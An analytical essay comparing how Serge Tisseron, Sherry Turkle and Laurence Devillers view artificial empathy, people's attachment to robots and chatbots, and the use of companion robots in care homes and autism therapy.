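# Serge Tisseron, Sherry Turkle and Laurence Devillers on Machines That Simulate Empathy

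## The three authors and the machines they discuss

Serge Tisseron is a French psychiatrist, Sherry Turkle is an American sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Laurence Devillers is a French computer scientist at Sorbonne University. All three write about artificial empathy, which is behaviour that gives a machine's user the impression of being understood and cared for, although the machine feels nothing. Examples include a robot seal that responds to the mood of the person stroking it and a chatbot that answers bad news with condolences.

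All three began writing about machines that simulate empathy well before ChatGPT, and all three were in the press again in late 2026. Turkle and Tisseron published new books that year, and on 4 December the French parliamentary channel Public Sénat published a conversation with Devillers. *Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs* (Jourdin, 2026) introduces her as a professor of AI alarmed at how fast the technology is moving. The three came to the subject from different professions and rely on different kinds of evidence.

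### Three careers

Tisseron trained as a psychiatrist, has a doctorate in psychology and interprets behaviour from a psychoanalytic perspective. Many French parents know him for the "3-6-9-12" guidelines on children and screens, which he devised in 2007. According to the AI news site ActuIA, he also invented a theatre game that schools use to develop empathy in children, and in 2013 he created an institute to study relations between humans and robots.

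Tisseron's first book on robots, *Le jour où mon robot m'aimera* ("The day my robot loves me", 2015), followed one book on the virtual and another on human empathy. Papadoudi-Ros (2018), in *Serge Tisseron, Le Jour où mon robot m’aimera. Vers l’empathie artificielle*, explains that he asked why people so readily credit robots with intelligence and emotions, whereas he saw American philosophers as asking whether a robot would one day really have them. He looked for the answer in objects people already live with, from toddlers' comfort blankets (drawing on the English psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott) to adults' keepsakes. He also drew on the history of images, including the eighth-century quarrel over icons and the decree of 787 that an image is only a sign. Because he reasons from old objects to new ones, the book offers many hypotheses but rather few observations of robot owners, of whom there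 were not many in 2015.

In *L'emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes* ("The insidious hold of talking machines", 2020), Tisseron turned from robots' bodies to voices. He says in an interview with Élucid, *Les IA sont plus dangereuses que les écrans et les réseaux sociaux* (2026), that he wrote the book as a warning, because a voice creates the illusion that a human being is present. His latest book on the subject is *Machines maternelles, Quand l'IA prend soin de nous* ("Maternal machines: when AI takes care of us", 2026). The title matches his remark, reported in Ludomag, that many people look to AI for a kind of substitute mother.

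Turkle earned a doctorate in sociology and personality psychology at Harvard in 1976 and is a licensed clinical psychologist. In *Alone Together* she describes herself as a psychologist with psychoanalytic training, in a passage that Cégep de Valleyfield (2024), a college in Quebec, reproduces for its students. She shares more of Tisseron's background than the label "MIT sociologist" suggests. Unlike him, she works by watching people with their machines and interviewing them.

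*Alone Together* (2011, in French *Seuls ensemble*, 2015) completed the trilogy that Turkle began with *The Second Self* (1984) and *Life on the Screen* (1995). Its first half is about robots and its second half about life on networks. Belaid (2018), in *Sherry Turkle*, reports that Turkle talked to schoolchildren, nursing-home residents and the designers of the machines for this book. She also used older interviews and her own Skype calls with her daughter. Such material is good for showing what an attachment is like for the person who has it, but not for measuring how common it is. Papadoudi-Ros (2016), in *Sherry Turkle, Seuls ensemble*, valued Turkle's observations as material for thought but found that she does not always back them up. Belaid regretted that they come only from America and Europe.

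Turkle's new book, *Artificial Intimacy: Who We Become When We Talk to Machines*, applies the same approach to chatbots and follows their users from childhood to old age and death. Hachette Book Group's *Artificial Intimacy* page lists the American sale date as 29 September 2026, and a New York Times review followed the next day. The bookseller Schweitzer Online had announced a British edition for about 10 September. Turkle is one of the book's cases. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) describes how her research associate fed her memoir into ChatGPT and told it to play Turkle's mother, who had died in 1968. Turkle found the answers sentimental and full of clichés. She knew that nobody was speaking to her but kept asking questions, including why her mother had left her father.

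Devillers builds and tests the kind of system that the other two observe from outside. She has worked on detecting emotion and on spoken dialogue with machines, and has held a research chair on emotion, manipulation and ethics at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. She has also sat on the country's pilot committee for digital ethics.

In one experiment, Devillers and her colleagues took two humanoid robots, Nao and Pepper, into a nursing home and let them detect residents' emotions and adjust to them. More than fifty people took part, with an average age of 85, none of them under legal guardianship. Devillers (2020) writes in *From traditional man-machine interfaces to empathic machines* that they reacted with curiosity and amusement but did not think the robots understood them. This is direct evidence of a sort that Tisseron's 2015 book mostly lacks. But residents with advanced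 dementia, for whom confusion on this point might matter most, probably did not take part, and a test session with an unfamiliar robot is weak evidence of how people would respond after living with one for a year.

Devillers's first book for a general audience, *Des robots et des hommes* ("Robots and humans", 2017), opens with a story set in 2025, in which five humanoid robots arrive in a Paris apartment building to look after five different people. It ends with eleven commandments for designers, which extend Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In between, Devillers tells readers not to fear social robots (robots made to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression) and to learn how they work. Dolbeau-Bandin (2018), in *Laurence Devillers, Des robots et des hommes, mythes, fantasmes et réalité*, called the book indispensable but thought it said too little about people's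 attachment to objects, and referred readers to Tisseron on that subject. Devillers's *Les robots émotionnels* ("Emotional robots", 2020) covers health, surveillance and sexuality, and includes ethics in its subtitle.

### From robot seals to chatbots

The machines changed a good deal while the three were writing. Turkle's early cases were toys: the Tamagotchi (a digital pet on a keyring), the furry, talking Furby and the robot dog Aibo. She added Paro, a robot baby seal that its Japanese makers developed in 1993 and that care homes use with elderly people. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026), Turkle treats these toys as the first generation of a line that now ends in chatbots. Tisseron's "talking machines" include Apple's assistant Siri, smart speakers and ChatGPT.

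Devillers defines a robot as a machine that gathers data through sensors, interprets them, and moves in and acts on its surroundings. A chatbot has no body, so strictly it is not a robot. Devillers and Tisseron still discuss the two together because both can give the same impression of concern.

The engineering behind that impression belongs to affective computing, the field that builds systems to recognise human emotions, reason about them and produce emotional expressions. Rosalind Picard of MIT named the field in a 1997 book. Computers handled information well but emotions poorly, and according to De Sainte Maresville's *Quand les machines apprennent à lire nos émotions* (2026), Picard bet that machines able to recognise and express emotion would make much better partners for people.

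Suppose a man tells his smart speaker, in a slow, flat voice, that his sister has stopped calling. Recognition software labels the sound of his voice "sadness". A reasoning step uses that label to choose a response, such as asking a question, changing the subject or offering comfort. Speech synthesis then produces the words in a suitable tone. Devillers gives "I'm sad too" as an example of the possible output. None of these steps requires the machine to be sad, because it chooses the sentence based on the label.

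The label may also be wrong. Devillers warned in 2020 that conversational agents (software that exchanges speech or text with a user) and social robots interact with people only "with a wide margin of error". She gave no figure, and her warning covers detecting, reasoning about and expressing emotion together, not just reading faces. Her account of emotion suggests why systems are likely to misread both faces and voices. An emotion has a felt side, a physiological side and an outward expression, and a camera or microphone picks up mainly the expression. People hide or exaggerate their expressions to suit the situation, following rules that differ between cultures and social groups. A system that treats every smile as a sign of happiness will therefore misread polite smiles.

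The margin of error matters more for the robots and speakers Devillers had in mind than for the text chatbots in Turkle's latest book. Someone who types out a quarrel with a sister to ChatGPT has already put the sadness into words, and the chatbot can produce a fitting reply without seeing a face or hearing a tone of voice. Devillers also wrote in 2020 that machines would not soon have the semantic skills to hold a conversation and share ideas, a claim that is now out of date. The margin of error could become important again because, according to the introduction to Tisseron's interview with Élucid, physical robots are close behind the chatbots, and those robots have cameras.

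### The dispute over "artificial empathy"

The two French authors, Tisseron and Devillers, seem to contradict each other about whether a robot can have artificial empathy. Tisseron's 2015 book is subtitled *Vers l'empathie artificielle* ("Towards artificial empathy"). Devillers stated in 2018 that a social robot has no artificial empathy and is only simulating when it tells its owner "I love you".

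That statement, however, is Dolbeau-Bandin's wording in the review of *Des robots et des hommes*, so it does not establish how Devillers uses the term. In her own 2020 article, Devillers writes that social robots "might be endowed with artificial empathy". She later calls the machine's "I'm sad too" a "deceit", in quotation marks, and adds that "this is not really empathy", because machines lack phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience such as pain, pleasure or cold. By her definition, empathy requires someone to feel an appropriate emotion in response to another person's and to distinguish it from the other person's. Her usage varies, since she denies that Nao and Pepper are, strictly speaking, empathic in an article with "empathic machines" in its title.

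Tisseron objects just as firmly to saying that robots have empathy. In the 2015 book, as Papadoudi-Ros quotes it, he calls the slogan "emotional robot has empathy" a lie and also a poison, because it encourages people to confuse human and machine. The slogan accompanied a European project, begun in 2006, to build robots that decode people's emotional signals and respond to them. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, that robots will always be machines for simulating. The "artificial" in his subtitle must therefore refer to the impression the robot gives, rather than to a new kind of feeling it has acquired.

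Most of the trouble comes from the word "artificial", which can mean man-made but real, as in artificial light, or imitation, as in an artificial flower. Anyone who hears "artificial empathy" in the first sense will want to deny that robots have it, while anyone who hears it in the second can say that they do without conceding any inner life. Dolbeau-Bandin goes on to describe robots that identify a person's emotions, answer with suitable gestures and keep up the illusion of understanding. This is artificial empathy in the second sense, so there is no disagreement here about what robots can do or feel.

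Turkle's preferred phrase is less ambiguous. Her website describes the danger that people come to think "pretend empathy is empathy enough". She is as clear as the French authors about what lies behind the performance, and told Laine Perfas that there is "no 'I' there" and nobody who cares about the user. She and Tisseron have each given the abbreviation for artificial intelligence a new meaning. Turkle calls artificial intimacy "our new AI", while Tisseron speaks of *interactions artificielles* ("artificial interactions") to keep the French abbreviation IA.

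### Who has debated whom

Tisseron and Devillers have shared a microphone at least twice. One occasion was a podcast by Talk Sapiens and the business newspaper La Tribune, with Philippe Mabille as host, on whether a robot can be a friend. The free-software association April made the transcript, *Le robot, mon ami ?*

On 4 February 2021, Tisseron and Devillers were both guests on *Grand bien vous fasse*, Ali Rebeihi's programme on the public radio station France Inter, to discuss the talking machines that were about to invade daily life. Each had published a book in 2020. The programme announcement, which ActuIA reprinted, combined the two titles in its promise of help against the "insidious hold" of talking machines and "emotional robots". It described these machines as imitating people without feeling anything and speaking without understanding a word. A few days later, Serreau (2021) recommended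 the programme to technology teachers on a French education ministry site. Both texts present the two guests as joint experts rather than opponents. Devillers's 2020 article also cites Tisseron's 2015 book on behavioural disorders in people's dealings with robots, but its reference list does not include Turkle.

There is no sign that Turkle has debated either Tisseron or Devillers. Neither Turkle nor Tisseron is known to have cited the other, although one of his forty or so books may well cite her in a footnote. The comparison between Turkle and the two French authors therefore relies on what they wrote separately, and reviewers have made most of the connections so far. Papadoudi-Ros, for instance, refers readers of *Seuls ensemble* to Tisseron's book on robots.

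Such links need checking, because Belaid's contrast between Turkle and Devillers is poorly supported on both sides. Belaid writes that Turkle brought out the positive role of robots, while Devillers believes that robots could gain the upper hand over humans. But Papadoudi-Ros found Turkle's *Seuls ensemble* deeply pessimistic, and Dolbeau-Bandin quotes Devillers, from the same book Belaid cites, as writing that robots equal or superior to humans "are not for tomorrow".

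## Why people become attached to machines

In everyday speech, attachment means any lasting emotional bond people form with other people, animals or objects. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby used the word more narrowly in his attachment theory, for an infant's bond with the adult who looks after it. Some chatbot users take comfort from chatbots, miss them and suffer when they disappear. According to Atlantico's *Jusqu'où vont réellement les relations entre IA et intelligence artificielle ?* (2026), researchers are only starting to ask whether this is true attachment. Such bonds plainly exist in the everyday sense, and Tisseron, Turkle and Devillers each try to explain how people can grow fond of something they know is a machine.

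### A machine among friends and family

Tisseron gave a short version of his explanation in *Le robot, mon ami ?*, the podcast with Devillers. The recording must date from the summer of 2020, although April dates it to July 2018. Mabille, the host, welcomes listeners back after a long absence due to lockdown and says that Devillers published *Les robots émotionnels* "last March". Devillers mentions an international partnership on AI that began in mid-June and holds its first meeting the next morning. Tisseron later added comments to the transcript in square brackets, each marked "Note de l'orateur" (speaker's note).

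In the conversation, Tisseron said that people have two systems for telling the living from the non-living. They use one to judge whether a thing has goals of its own, and they judge machines correctly because they know there is a programmer behind them. They use the other to decide whether to include a creature in their circle of relations, and they can include a machine even if they don't think it is alive or autonomous. In his added notes, Tisseron calls this second system fast and intuitive. He writes that people will not confuse machines with humans, but may feel as familiar with them as with their family and friends, and so be too uncritical of the machines' manipulations.

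In Tisseron's view, eyes and a voice do the most to make people accept a machine. He cited the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, who showed that people look a robot in the eyes even when the eyes are obviously mechanical, as if they expected something from its gaze. A voice makes people overestimate the machine. Someone who asks a passer-by for directions rightly assumes that the passer-by can do much more than that, and people assume the same of a machine that talks. Owners of smart speakers test them with trick questions, find that they are not very clever, and look forward to the next model.

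None of this proves that the second system exists. People who look a robot in the eyes do not necessarily treat it as one of the family, and Tisseron named no experiment on the circle of relations. But his description fits people who are attached to a machine without being mistaken about what it is. Turkle is one of them. According to So, she could not take her eyes off the screen when ChatGPT played her dead mother.

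Tisseron also distinguishes anthropomorphism, which he defines as knowingly projecting thoughts and feelings onto a thing, from animism, which is believing that the thing really has them. Scolding a robot vacuum cleaner for getting stuck under the sofa is anthropomorphism, while worrying that the scolding hurt its feelings is animism.

Tisseron fears that people will slide from one to the other. In *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre* (Tisseron, 2018), a newspaper article whose title means "The robot must remain a tool like any other", he warned that "artificial emotions" and machine humour would make it very hard to remember that robots have no awareness of what they do. Users would know that a machine has no emotions, be unable to stop acting as if it had, and perhaps end up believing it. At worst, someone might risk their life to save a robot from damage, although its parts are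 easy to replace. Tisseron called this state "cognitive dissonance" and credited the idea to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. (Psychologists normally use the term for the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash.)

Tisseron told Université Paris Diderot that people will have the illusion that robots resemble them and, at the same time, remain able to disconnect them like any other device. The title *Le jour où mon robot m'aimera* describes the point at which the illusion takes over completely. Tisseron said he would have reached that point if he came to believe one day that his robot loved him.

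### Looking after machines and expecting less of people

Turkle's explanation starts with the care a machine requires. The owner of a Tamagotchi had to feed and amuse it on a schedule. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, Turkle writes that children and their parents became emotionally attached to the toy after taking care of it. She attributes this to "the vulnerability of people", since the toy had no empathy. Having cared for the machine, its owners came to think that it cared for them. Rachel Feltman, who hosts the podcast *What happens when AI becomes your friend?* (Kane, DelViscio and colleagues, 2026), still remembers the sound of her Tamagotchi falling into a glass of milk when she was little more than five.

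The last step in Turkle's account is a change in what people expect of one another. *Alone Together* is subtitled *Why We Expect More from Technology and Less from Each Other*. In Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she describes how life on screens gave people "the pleasures of companionship without the demands of friendship". Real friends, who have bad days and want something back, can then seem like hard work. She told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people begin to judge their dealings with one another by what a chatbot can deliver. Tisseron had expressed a similar fear in his 2018 article, that people would come to expect a robot's constant availability and predictability from humans.

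One of Turkle's own interviews suggests that low expectations of other people can also lead to attachment to machines. Turkle (2007) quotes a graduate student who would trade in her boyfriend for a sophisticated Japanese robot if it produced "caring behavior". The student wanted a "feeling of civility" in the house and would happily supply the illusion that somebody was there. She already expected little of her boyfriend. Turkle concluded that these machines had revealed how alone people feel with each other. Interviews alone cannot show whether machines teach people to expect less of one another or appeal most to people who already expect little.

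A Tamagotchi needs feeding, and Turkle summarised her work on such toys as "We love what we nurture". This explains attachment to chatbots like ChatGPT less well, because they do not need care. According to Hachette Book Group's description of *Artificial Intimacy*, chatbots listen, support and ask "for nothing in return".

Turkle puts more weight on other causes of attachment to chatbots. In her interview with Laine Perfas, she calls social media a "gateway drug" because it taught people to turn to a screen when they felt sad or bored. She also calls the use of the first person the "original sin of chatbots", since people are biologically inclined to respond to an "I". This is similar to Tisseron's point about the voice.

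### Teddy bears, cars and the argument about confusion

Devillers gave the simplest explanation of the three. She said in the podcast that a small child adores a teddy bear and a man adores his car, and that each fantasises about the relationship. She called these projections deliberate, and said people who become fond of a robot are knowingly doing the same with a more sophisticated object. She added that an object which reacts and talks is hard to call a mere tool, and that its speech can manipulate people. She saw more danger in this manipulation, and in what the companies behind the machine want, than in any mistake about what the machine is.

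Tisseron also began with childhood objects, in his case comfort blankets, so he would probably accept the comparison with a teddy bear. Turkle rejects the comparison with a car. The Common Reader's review of *Artificial Intimacy* reports her view that naming one's car is "a projection of personhood onto the inanimate", whereas chatbots behave in ways that make people feel "seen, heard, and even loved". She has a point, because a child who talks to a teddy bear makes up both halves of the conversation and can stop or change the story at will, but a company has shaped what a chatbot says to its user.

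The podcast turned into an argument when Devillers complained that frightening talk about robots fascinates everyone and makes them forget that the machines can really do "not much". She had watched many people with such machines, including care-home residents, people with disabilities, and younger and older users. She had seen little confusion between the machines and human beings, and had not really found anyone who was fooled. Tisseron protested that listeners might now think he was afraid, when he was trying to anticipate risks. Devillers replied that he was not the one who was afraid, and that the language frightened people.

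Tisseron and Devillers agreed more than they seemed to. Tisseron said his latest book was about the power of speech to manipulate, and Devillers replied that hers was too. He compared robotics to the car industry in 1920, when nobody worried enough about safety, and said he hoped to live long enough to see very advanced robots.

Devillers's observations also do little to weaken Tisseron's theory. She reported that people do not mistake robots for humans, but he had never said that adults in general would. Her evidence does count against a widespread shift to animism, at least with the machines of 2020. A test of his main claim would have to check whether people are less critical of advice when it comes from a machine they are used to, and neither of them described one.

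### The soldiers and their bomb-disposal machines

Tisseron's best example of attachment only partly fits his own theory. In the podcast, he said the American military command had noticed that soldiers in charge of bomb-disposal robots did not regard them as simple objects. Some became depressed when their robot was damaged. Some asked for military honours for a robot destroyed in an explosion. Others wanted a badly damaged robot repaired at any price, so that they could have the same one back, with the same serial number.

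Devillers interrupted to say that these were not robots but remotely operated objects. She was right by her own definition of a robot, because a soldier made the decisions. Tisseron conceded the point. The machines had no voice or eyes, and he described them as boxes on caterpillar tracks with a jointed arm and a camera.

The soldiers' grief is no less real after her correction, and it is more striking because they became attached to something less capable than a robot. The correction also creates a problem for Tisseron, who had just named gaze and voice as the features that win people over. When Mabille asked whether this was any different from being attached to an old car, Tisseron said the difference would come when cars began to talk. But the bomb-disposal machines did not talk either, so people can become attached to a machine without a voice, even if a voice may strengthen attachment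 or make it more common.

The rest of Tisseron's theory holds up better. No soldier needed to think the box was alive to count it as a comrade. Turkle's idea fits to the extent that soldiers looked after their machines, although the machines never signalled that they needed care, as a Tamagotchi does. Devillers's teddy bear fits surprisingly well. A child who has lost a bear usually won't accept an identical one from the shop, much like the soldiers who insisted on the serial number. These machines went up to bombs so that the soldiers did not have to, which may have mattered most, but none of the three accounts mentions it.

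The story needs some caution, because Tisseron gave no numbers and named no study. "Some soldiers" could be a handful or a large share.

### What changed with chatbots

Several of Devillers's claims from 2020, including her doubts about conversation, depended on machines being weak. She said in the podcast that users could learn to unmask conversational agents by leading them into nonsense. She also ruled out machines becoming creative or acquiring functions that no engineer had planned. Today's chatbots keep up long conversations on almost any subject and do many things that nobody specifically programmed them to do. Tisseron said in the same podcast that people still talked little with their smartphones, but he correctly expected this to change within a few years.

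One part of the unmasking claim still holds. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) describes a study from the universities of Zurich and Amsterdam that found AI-generated messages still "systematically distinguishable from human communication". However, this does not protect people from attachment, because those who open ChatGPT already know that they are writing to a machine.

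Expert knowledge does not always keep people from animism either. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Gleick writes about the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who follows the philosophical literature on consciousness. In May 2026 Dawkins described hours of conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He gave it a novel he was writing, and its response moved him to tell it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Dawkins is an animist in Tisseron's terms, but he did not show the confusion that Devillers looked for, because he did not take Claude for a human being. Calling his animism a mistake requires assuming that chatbots are not conscious, as Tisseron, Turkle and Devillers all do.

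In Tisseron's recent work, the user of a "maternal machine" takes the role of the child, whereas the owner of a Tamagotchi plays the parent. In his talks he has linked the search for a substitute mother to dependence. He described the appeal of such a machine earlier, in the interview with Université Paris Diderot, when he imagined a robot that was always attentive and never talked about itself.

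Tisseron also sees a business model in attachment. In the interview with Élucid, he contrasts the "economy of attention" behind social networks with a new "economy of attachment", in which companies closely tailor what they offer to each person. Social networks profit when people keep looking at them, and a company that sells a companion can also profit from people's reluctance to leave it. Turkle draws the same contrast in MIT News' *Social media came for our attention. Now AI comes for our attachment*.

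Tisseron told Université Paris Diderot that manufacturers would probably choose robots that monopolise their owners, because these would also be excellent at selling things. He preferred "humanising" robots, which would find neighbours who shared their owners' interests and remind owners of friends' birthdays.

Turkle's latest findings are about children. Kitson reports that parents told Turkle of children who were convinced there was a person inside the computer or phone. The Common Reader's review retells the book's case of an eight-year-old boy in Chicago who talks to his grandparents in China on the same phone he uses for ChatGPT. He thinks of them all as personalities he can reach by phone. In MIT News' *Getting too close to an AI chatbot?*, Turkle says that children build an inner life by taking in the people around them, and that with a chatbot "there is nothing to bring inside".

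These cases conflict with Devillers's impression in 2020 that there was little confusion. They fit Tisseron's view better, since he said in the podcast that children and old people were the most likely to be confused. But they cannot show how common the confusion is. The accounts of children who believe there is a person inside the device come from parents, who may mistake a child's game for a belief. In June 2025, a post on Turkle's social media account invited "parents using AI with kids" to volunteer for interviews. If those volunteers supplied the accounts, they were probably not typical parents.

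The figures in circulation do not fill the gap. Hachette Book Group states in its description that over 70% of American teenagers and nearly a third of adults relied on AI for companionship and emotional support as of 2025. In the blurb for the British edition, Hachette adds that eight in ten members of Generation Z say they could form a deep emotional attachment to a machine, which does not show how many have formed one. Hachette names no survey in either text. The figure for teenagers is close to the 72% that the American non-profit Common Sense Media reported in 2025, but that was the share who had used an AI companion at least once, not the share who relied on one.

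### Tool or colleague?

Tisseron appears to have reversed his advice on how to think about these machines. In his 2018 article, he insisted that a robot must remain a tool. But in March 2026 he told an audience at Ludoviales, an event on digital education, that people must learn to treat AI "as colleagues rather than tools" (Fourcaud, 2026, *At Ludoviales, Serge Tisseron warns*).

Tisseron used the word "tool" to make a different point each time. In 2018 he argued that robots should replace people only in jobs that involve no contact with others, such as dirty or dangerous ones, and should otherwise help professionals do their work better. In 2026 he argued that because AI is "full of errors", nobody should use it as they would a simple, reliable instrument. A teacher can follow both pieces of advice by checking a lesson plan from ChatGPT as carefully as she would check a new colleague's,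 and then teaching the lesson herself.

The new advice is less consistent with Tisseron's theory of attachment. He fears that machines will escape criticism once they enter a person's circle of relations, and colleagues belong to that circle. In his 2018 article, he also warned that people would forget the programmer behind the machine, and the word "colleague" makes that easier. Tisseron may think that machines have already entered the circle and want to move them further out, since people are usually more guarded with a colleague than with a mother, but Fourcaud does not report him saying so.

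People can be just as cautious without the metaphor. Guillaud (2026), in *Désanthropomorphiser l’IA*, presents a proposal by the linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, who studies how people interact with computers. They want people to describe AI systems by their functions and to reserve the language of action for the humans who use them. The teacher would then say she had produced a lesson plan with software that sometimes gets facts wrong. She would have the same reason to check the plan, and her pupils would not hear her talk about the software as if it worked at the school.

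## Simulated empathy in care: comfort and deception

The case for machines that simulate empathy looks strongest in care homes, where many residents are lonely and the staff have little time. In *Alone Together*, Turkle draws on several years of visits to nursing homes in Massachusetts, where she and her assistants gave residents Paro, the robot dog Aibo and a robot doll called My Real Baby. She left four dolls in one home over a summer and found seven in the autumn, because the nurses had bought more on eBay. Turkle accepts that the machines comforted people, but she thinks people may give up too much when they settle for that comfort.

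### Turkle's case against robot companions

For Turkle, care requires someone who can understand the person receiving it. At a 2005 symposium called "Caring Machines", she asked whether a machine could care. Some participants answered that machines would take care of people without caring about them. One physician saw no difference between a computer that cuts a patient's toenails and one that talks to a lonely patient. Turkle thought that using the word "care" for both obscured a large difference. A machine can cut toenails well without understanding anybody, but a lonely person with a story to tell needs someone who can understand it.

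In Turkle's view, robots only perform understanding. Miriam, a 72-year-old resident, confided in the robot Paro and felt better, although it "had understood nothing". Turkle's colleagues objected that people perform for one another all the time. She replied that a person who pretends to care is also capable of caring, whereas a robot "can only pretend".

Turkle argues that accepting the performance is one way people come to expect less of one another, including their own families. Her example is Tim, 53, whose mother lived in the same home as Miriam. He had hated leaving his mother in a room where she sat staring at a wall, but once she had Paro in her lap, he found it "easier to walk out that door". Turkle asks whether anyone should want to make it easier for children to leave their parents. She concludes that the comfort is real but does not settle whether the robots are good for people.

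Turkle's argument depends mostly on the claim that comfort from robots lowers people's expectations of one another, and she has the least evidence for this claim. Tim could agree that Paro understands nothing and still be glad that his mother has it. He visited several times a week, and Turkle does not report that he came less often afterwards. When residents could choose between a robot and a member of Turkle's team, most chose the person, so their expectations of people had apparently not fallen.

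Turkle answers the objection that a robot is better than nobody with a question she heard from schoolchildren: "Don't we have people for these jobs?" A shortage of carers results from decisions about money and time, and people who treat it as inevitable stop looking for other solutions. This is a fair point about society, but a nursing home director cannot reverse those decisions by refusing a robot. Turkle felt this difficulty herself, and in the poorest homes she was sometimes content if residents had "something to talk to".

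Turkle does not object to robots that deliver medicine, reach high shelves or detect a fall. Some old people told her they would prefer a robot to bathe them, because it would intrude less on their privacy. This is a problem for her first premise, since they liked the idea precisely because nobody would be there. After Turkle broke a bone on icy steps, hospital orderlies joked with her as they wheeled her between tests, and one gave her a high five. The experience made her less sure that a robot could take over even the simple jobs without loss.

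### Andy and his robot doll

Andy, a 76-year-old former insurance agent, was alert and very lonely. His children no longer visited him at the nursing home. When Turkle gave him a My Real Baby doll, he put his favourite baseball cap on it and stood it on the windowsill to show visitors. Within weeks he was holding it like a child, giving it its bottle and calling it Minnie. After three months he renamed it Edith, after his ex-wife, and said it had something of her face. He told it things about the divorce that he had never said to her, and imagined ways they might get back together, perhaps after his death. He said the doll "lets me take everything inside me out", and assured the researchers that he knew it was a toy.

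Turkle values the chance this gave Andy to express himself and reflect. But she compares the doll with a psychoanalytic therapist, who cures patients mainly through their relationship. Patients bring old habits into that relationship, and the therapist points them out and pushes back. A therapist could have asked Andy why he needed the reunion so badly, but the doll could only laugh or ask for its bottle. Turkle calls such robots "one-half of a good idea" and suggests that a person working with Andy might supply the rest.

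Comparing a robot with a therapist sets a high standard, since Andy did not even have enough visitors. Another woman in the study, Adele, 78, suggested a more modest comparison. Her great-aunt used to talk to a family photograph, and Adele wondered whether that might be better than talking to Paro. With a photograph, she said, "I know I'm in my memories", but she was less certain with a robot. A robot that cries for food can interrupt a memory by drawing the person's attention back to the present.

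The clearest harm in Turkle's chapter was to a two-year-old girl, in a private home rather than the nursing home. She was with her great-grandmother Edna, 82, when the researchers brought a My Real Baby to Edna's home. Edna spent most of the next hour feeding and soothing the robot while the child tried to win her attention with biscuits. Edna said afterwards that she would not want one of the robots. A single visit with a new object cannot show that a robot would permanently displace a child, but it does show that a robot can draw attention away from family members in the same room.

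### Who deceives whom?

Turkle calls the exchange between people and these robots "fundamentally deceitful", yet Andy knew he was holding a robot. A robot has no beliefs or intentions and cannot set out to mislead anyone, so if there is deception, some person must be responsible for it.

Tisseron blames the manufacturers for the deception. He told Université Paris Cité that robots have no emotions but that their manufacturers have a tremendous desire for power. He called the "has empathy" slogan a lie, and he was equally blunt about Pepper, which the head of its manufacturer, SoftBank, had presented as a robot with a heart. Tisseron told Le Quotidien du médecin that Pepper has no more heart than a washing machine and that its simulated affection is meant to reassure people and get them to buy it.

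Devillers also blames people who oversell machines, including some fellow scientists. She gave examples to a parliamentary inquiry on bioethics in October 2018 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Laurence Devillers*, 2018). The humanoid robot Sophia had answered questions at the United Nations, but from a script. At a health forum, a boy had moved an object by thinking of a red circle. Such systems typically distinguish about four signals after training, which may be enough to steer a wheelchair. Without an explanation, though, an audience could mistake the demonstration for telepathy. Devillers was angrier about hidden commercial interests. She said Amazon had patented a system to detect when isolated people were sad and aim marketing at them, and called this unbearable.

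Honest advertising would address much of what Tisseron and Devillers object to here, but not Turkle's main objection, which is that people know the care is a performance and accept it anyway. If the box had said that the doll felt nothing, Andy would have agreed and gone on talking to it. Turkle also worries about ordinary deception when she asks whether seeing a parent content with a robot misleads relatives into feeling less need to visit, though in that case the relatives are partly deceiving themselves.

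Honest labels are of little use to a person with dementia who cannot understand or remember them. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) addresses this problem and points out that human carers sometimes deceive people too, for example when a delusion makes it hard to keep someone clean or safe. A robot that fully copied a human carer would have to do the same. Some researchers oppose this because patients might become too dependent or lose human relationships, while others regard it as unavoidable. But a nurse who tells a white lie can judge whether it is helping and stop, whereas Paro responds in the same way whether the person holding it is amused or believes it is alive.

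Turkle found that people were most comfortable giving companion robots to patients with dementia. She suspects they should be least comfortable doing so, because dementia frightens these patients and they may need human attention most.

### Robots that bring people together

Tisseron accepts more uses of robots in care than his attacks on advertising suggest. In the interview with Le Quotidien du médecin, he approved of automated hospital trolleys, robots that stimulate residents of retirement homes, and even humanoids that meet patients in the corridor and ask how they are. The last example is surprising, since the robot has no interest in the answer. In the 2020 podcast that April transcribed, however, he warned that once a hospital robot asks patients whether they slept well, they will credit it with much greater abilities. He apparently accepts the greeting as long as patients draw no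 conclusions from it, which a hospital can hardly guarantee.

Tisseron has a stronger case for therapeutic mediation, in which a robot helps a patient and a therapist, or a resident and a carer, relate to each other. He has developed this idea with Frédéric Tordo, a psychotherapist who, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *The robot in the ASD clinic*, co-founded Tisseron's institute. Tordo, Duris and Labossière (2021), in *Utilisation des jeux vidéo et des robots en psychothérapies*, distinguish this from treatment by the machine itself. A therapist can use a robot to build trust and communication with a patient, or as a medium within psychotherapy.

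Autism is their main example. *L'enfant, les robots et les écrans*, by Tisseron, Tordo and colleagues, includes a chapter by Tordo on robots in psychotherapy with autistic children. Another chapter describes bringing a robot into an institution for autistic adolescents as a "collective adventure". A child who finds it hard to speak to an adult may speak through a robot, and the therapist can then respond. The robot does not need to seem caring, because the therapist is there to care. It does not need to look very human either, and the magazine Version Femina reported that therapists prefer it not to.

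Carers can use a robot in a similar way with people who have dementia. A practice guide from Fondation Médéric Alzheimer (2023) recommends animal-shaped robots as something soothing to touch and as a subject of conversation. Turkle similarly suggested that a person should work with Andy and the doll. She and Tisseron therefore have similar views on how to use a robot well, but their solution requires staff time, and a lack of it is a common reason for buying robots.

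There is little firm evidence that robots improve autistic children's social skills. In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) combined five randomised trials with 151 autistic children and found no statistically significant improvement. These trials used humanoid robots in several kinds of training, so they only indirectly test the psychotherapy that Tisseron and Tordo describe.

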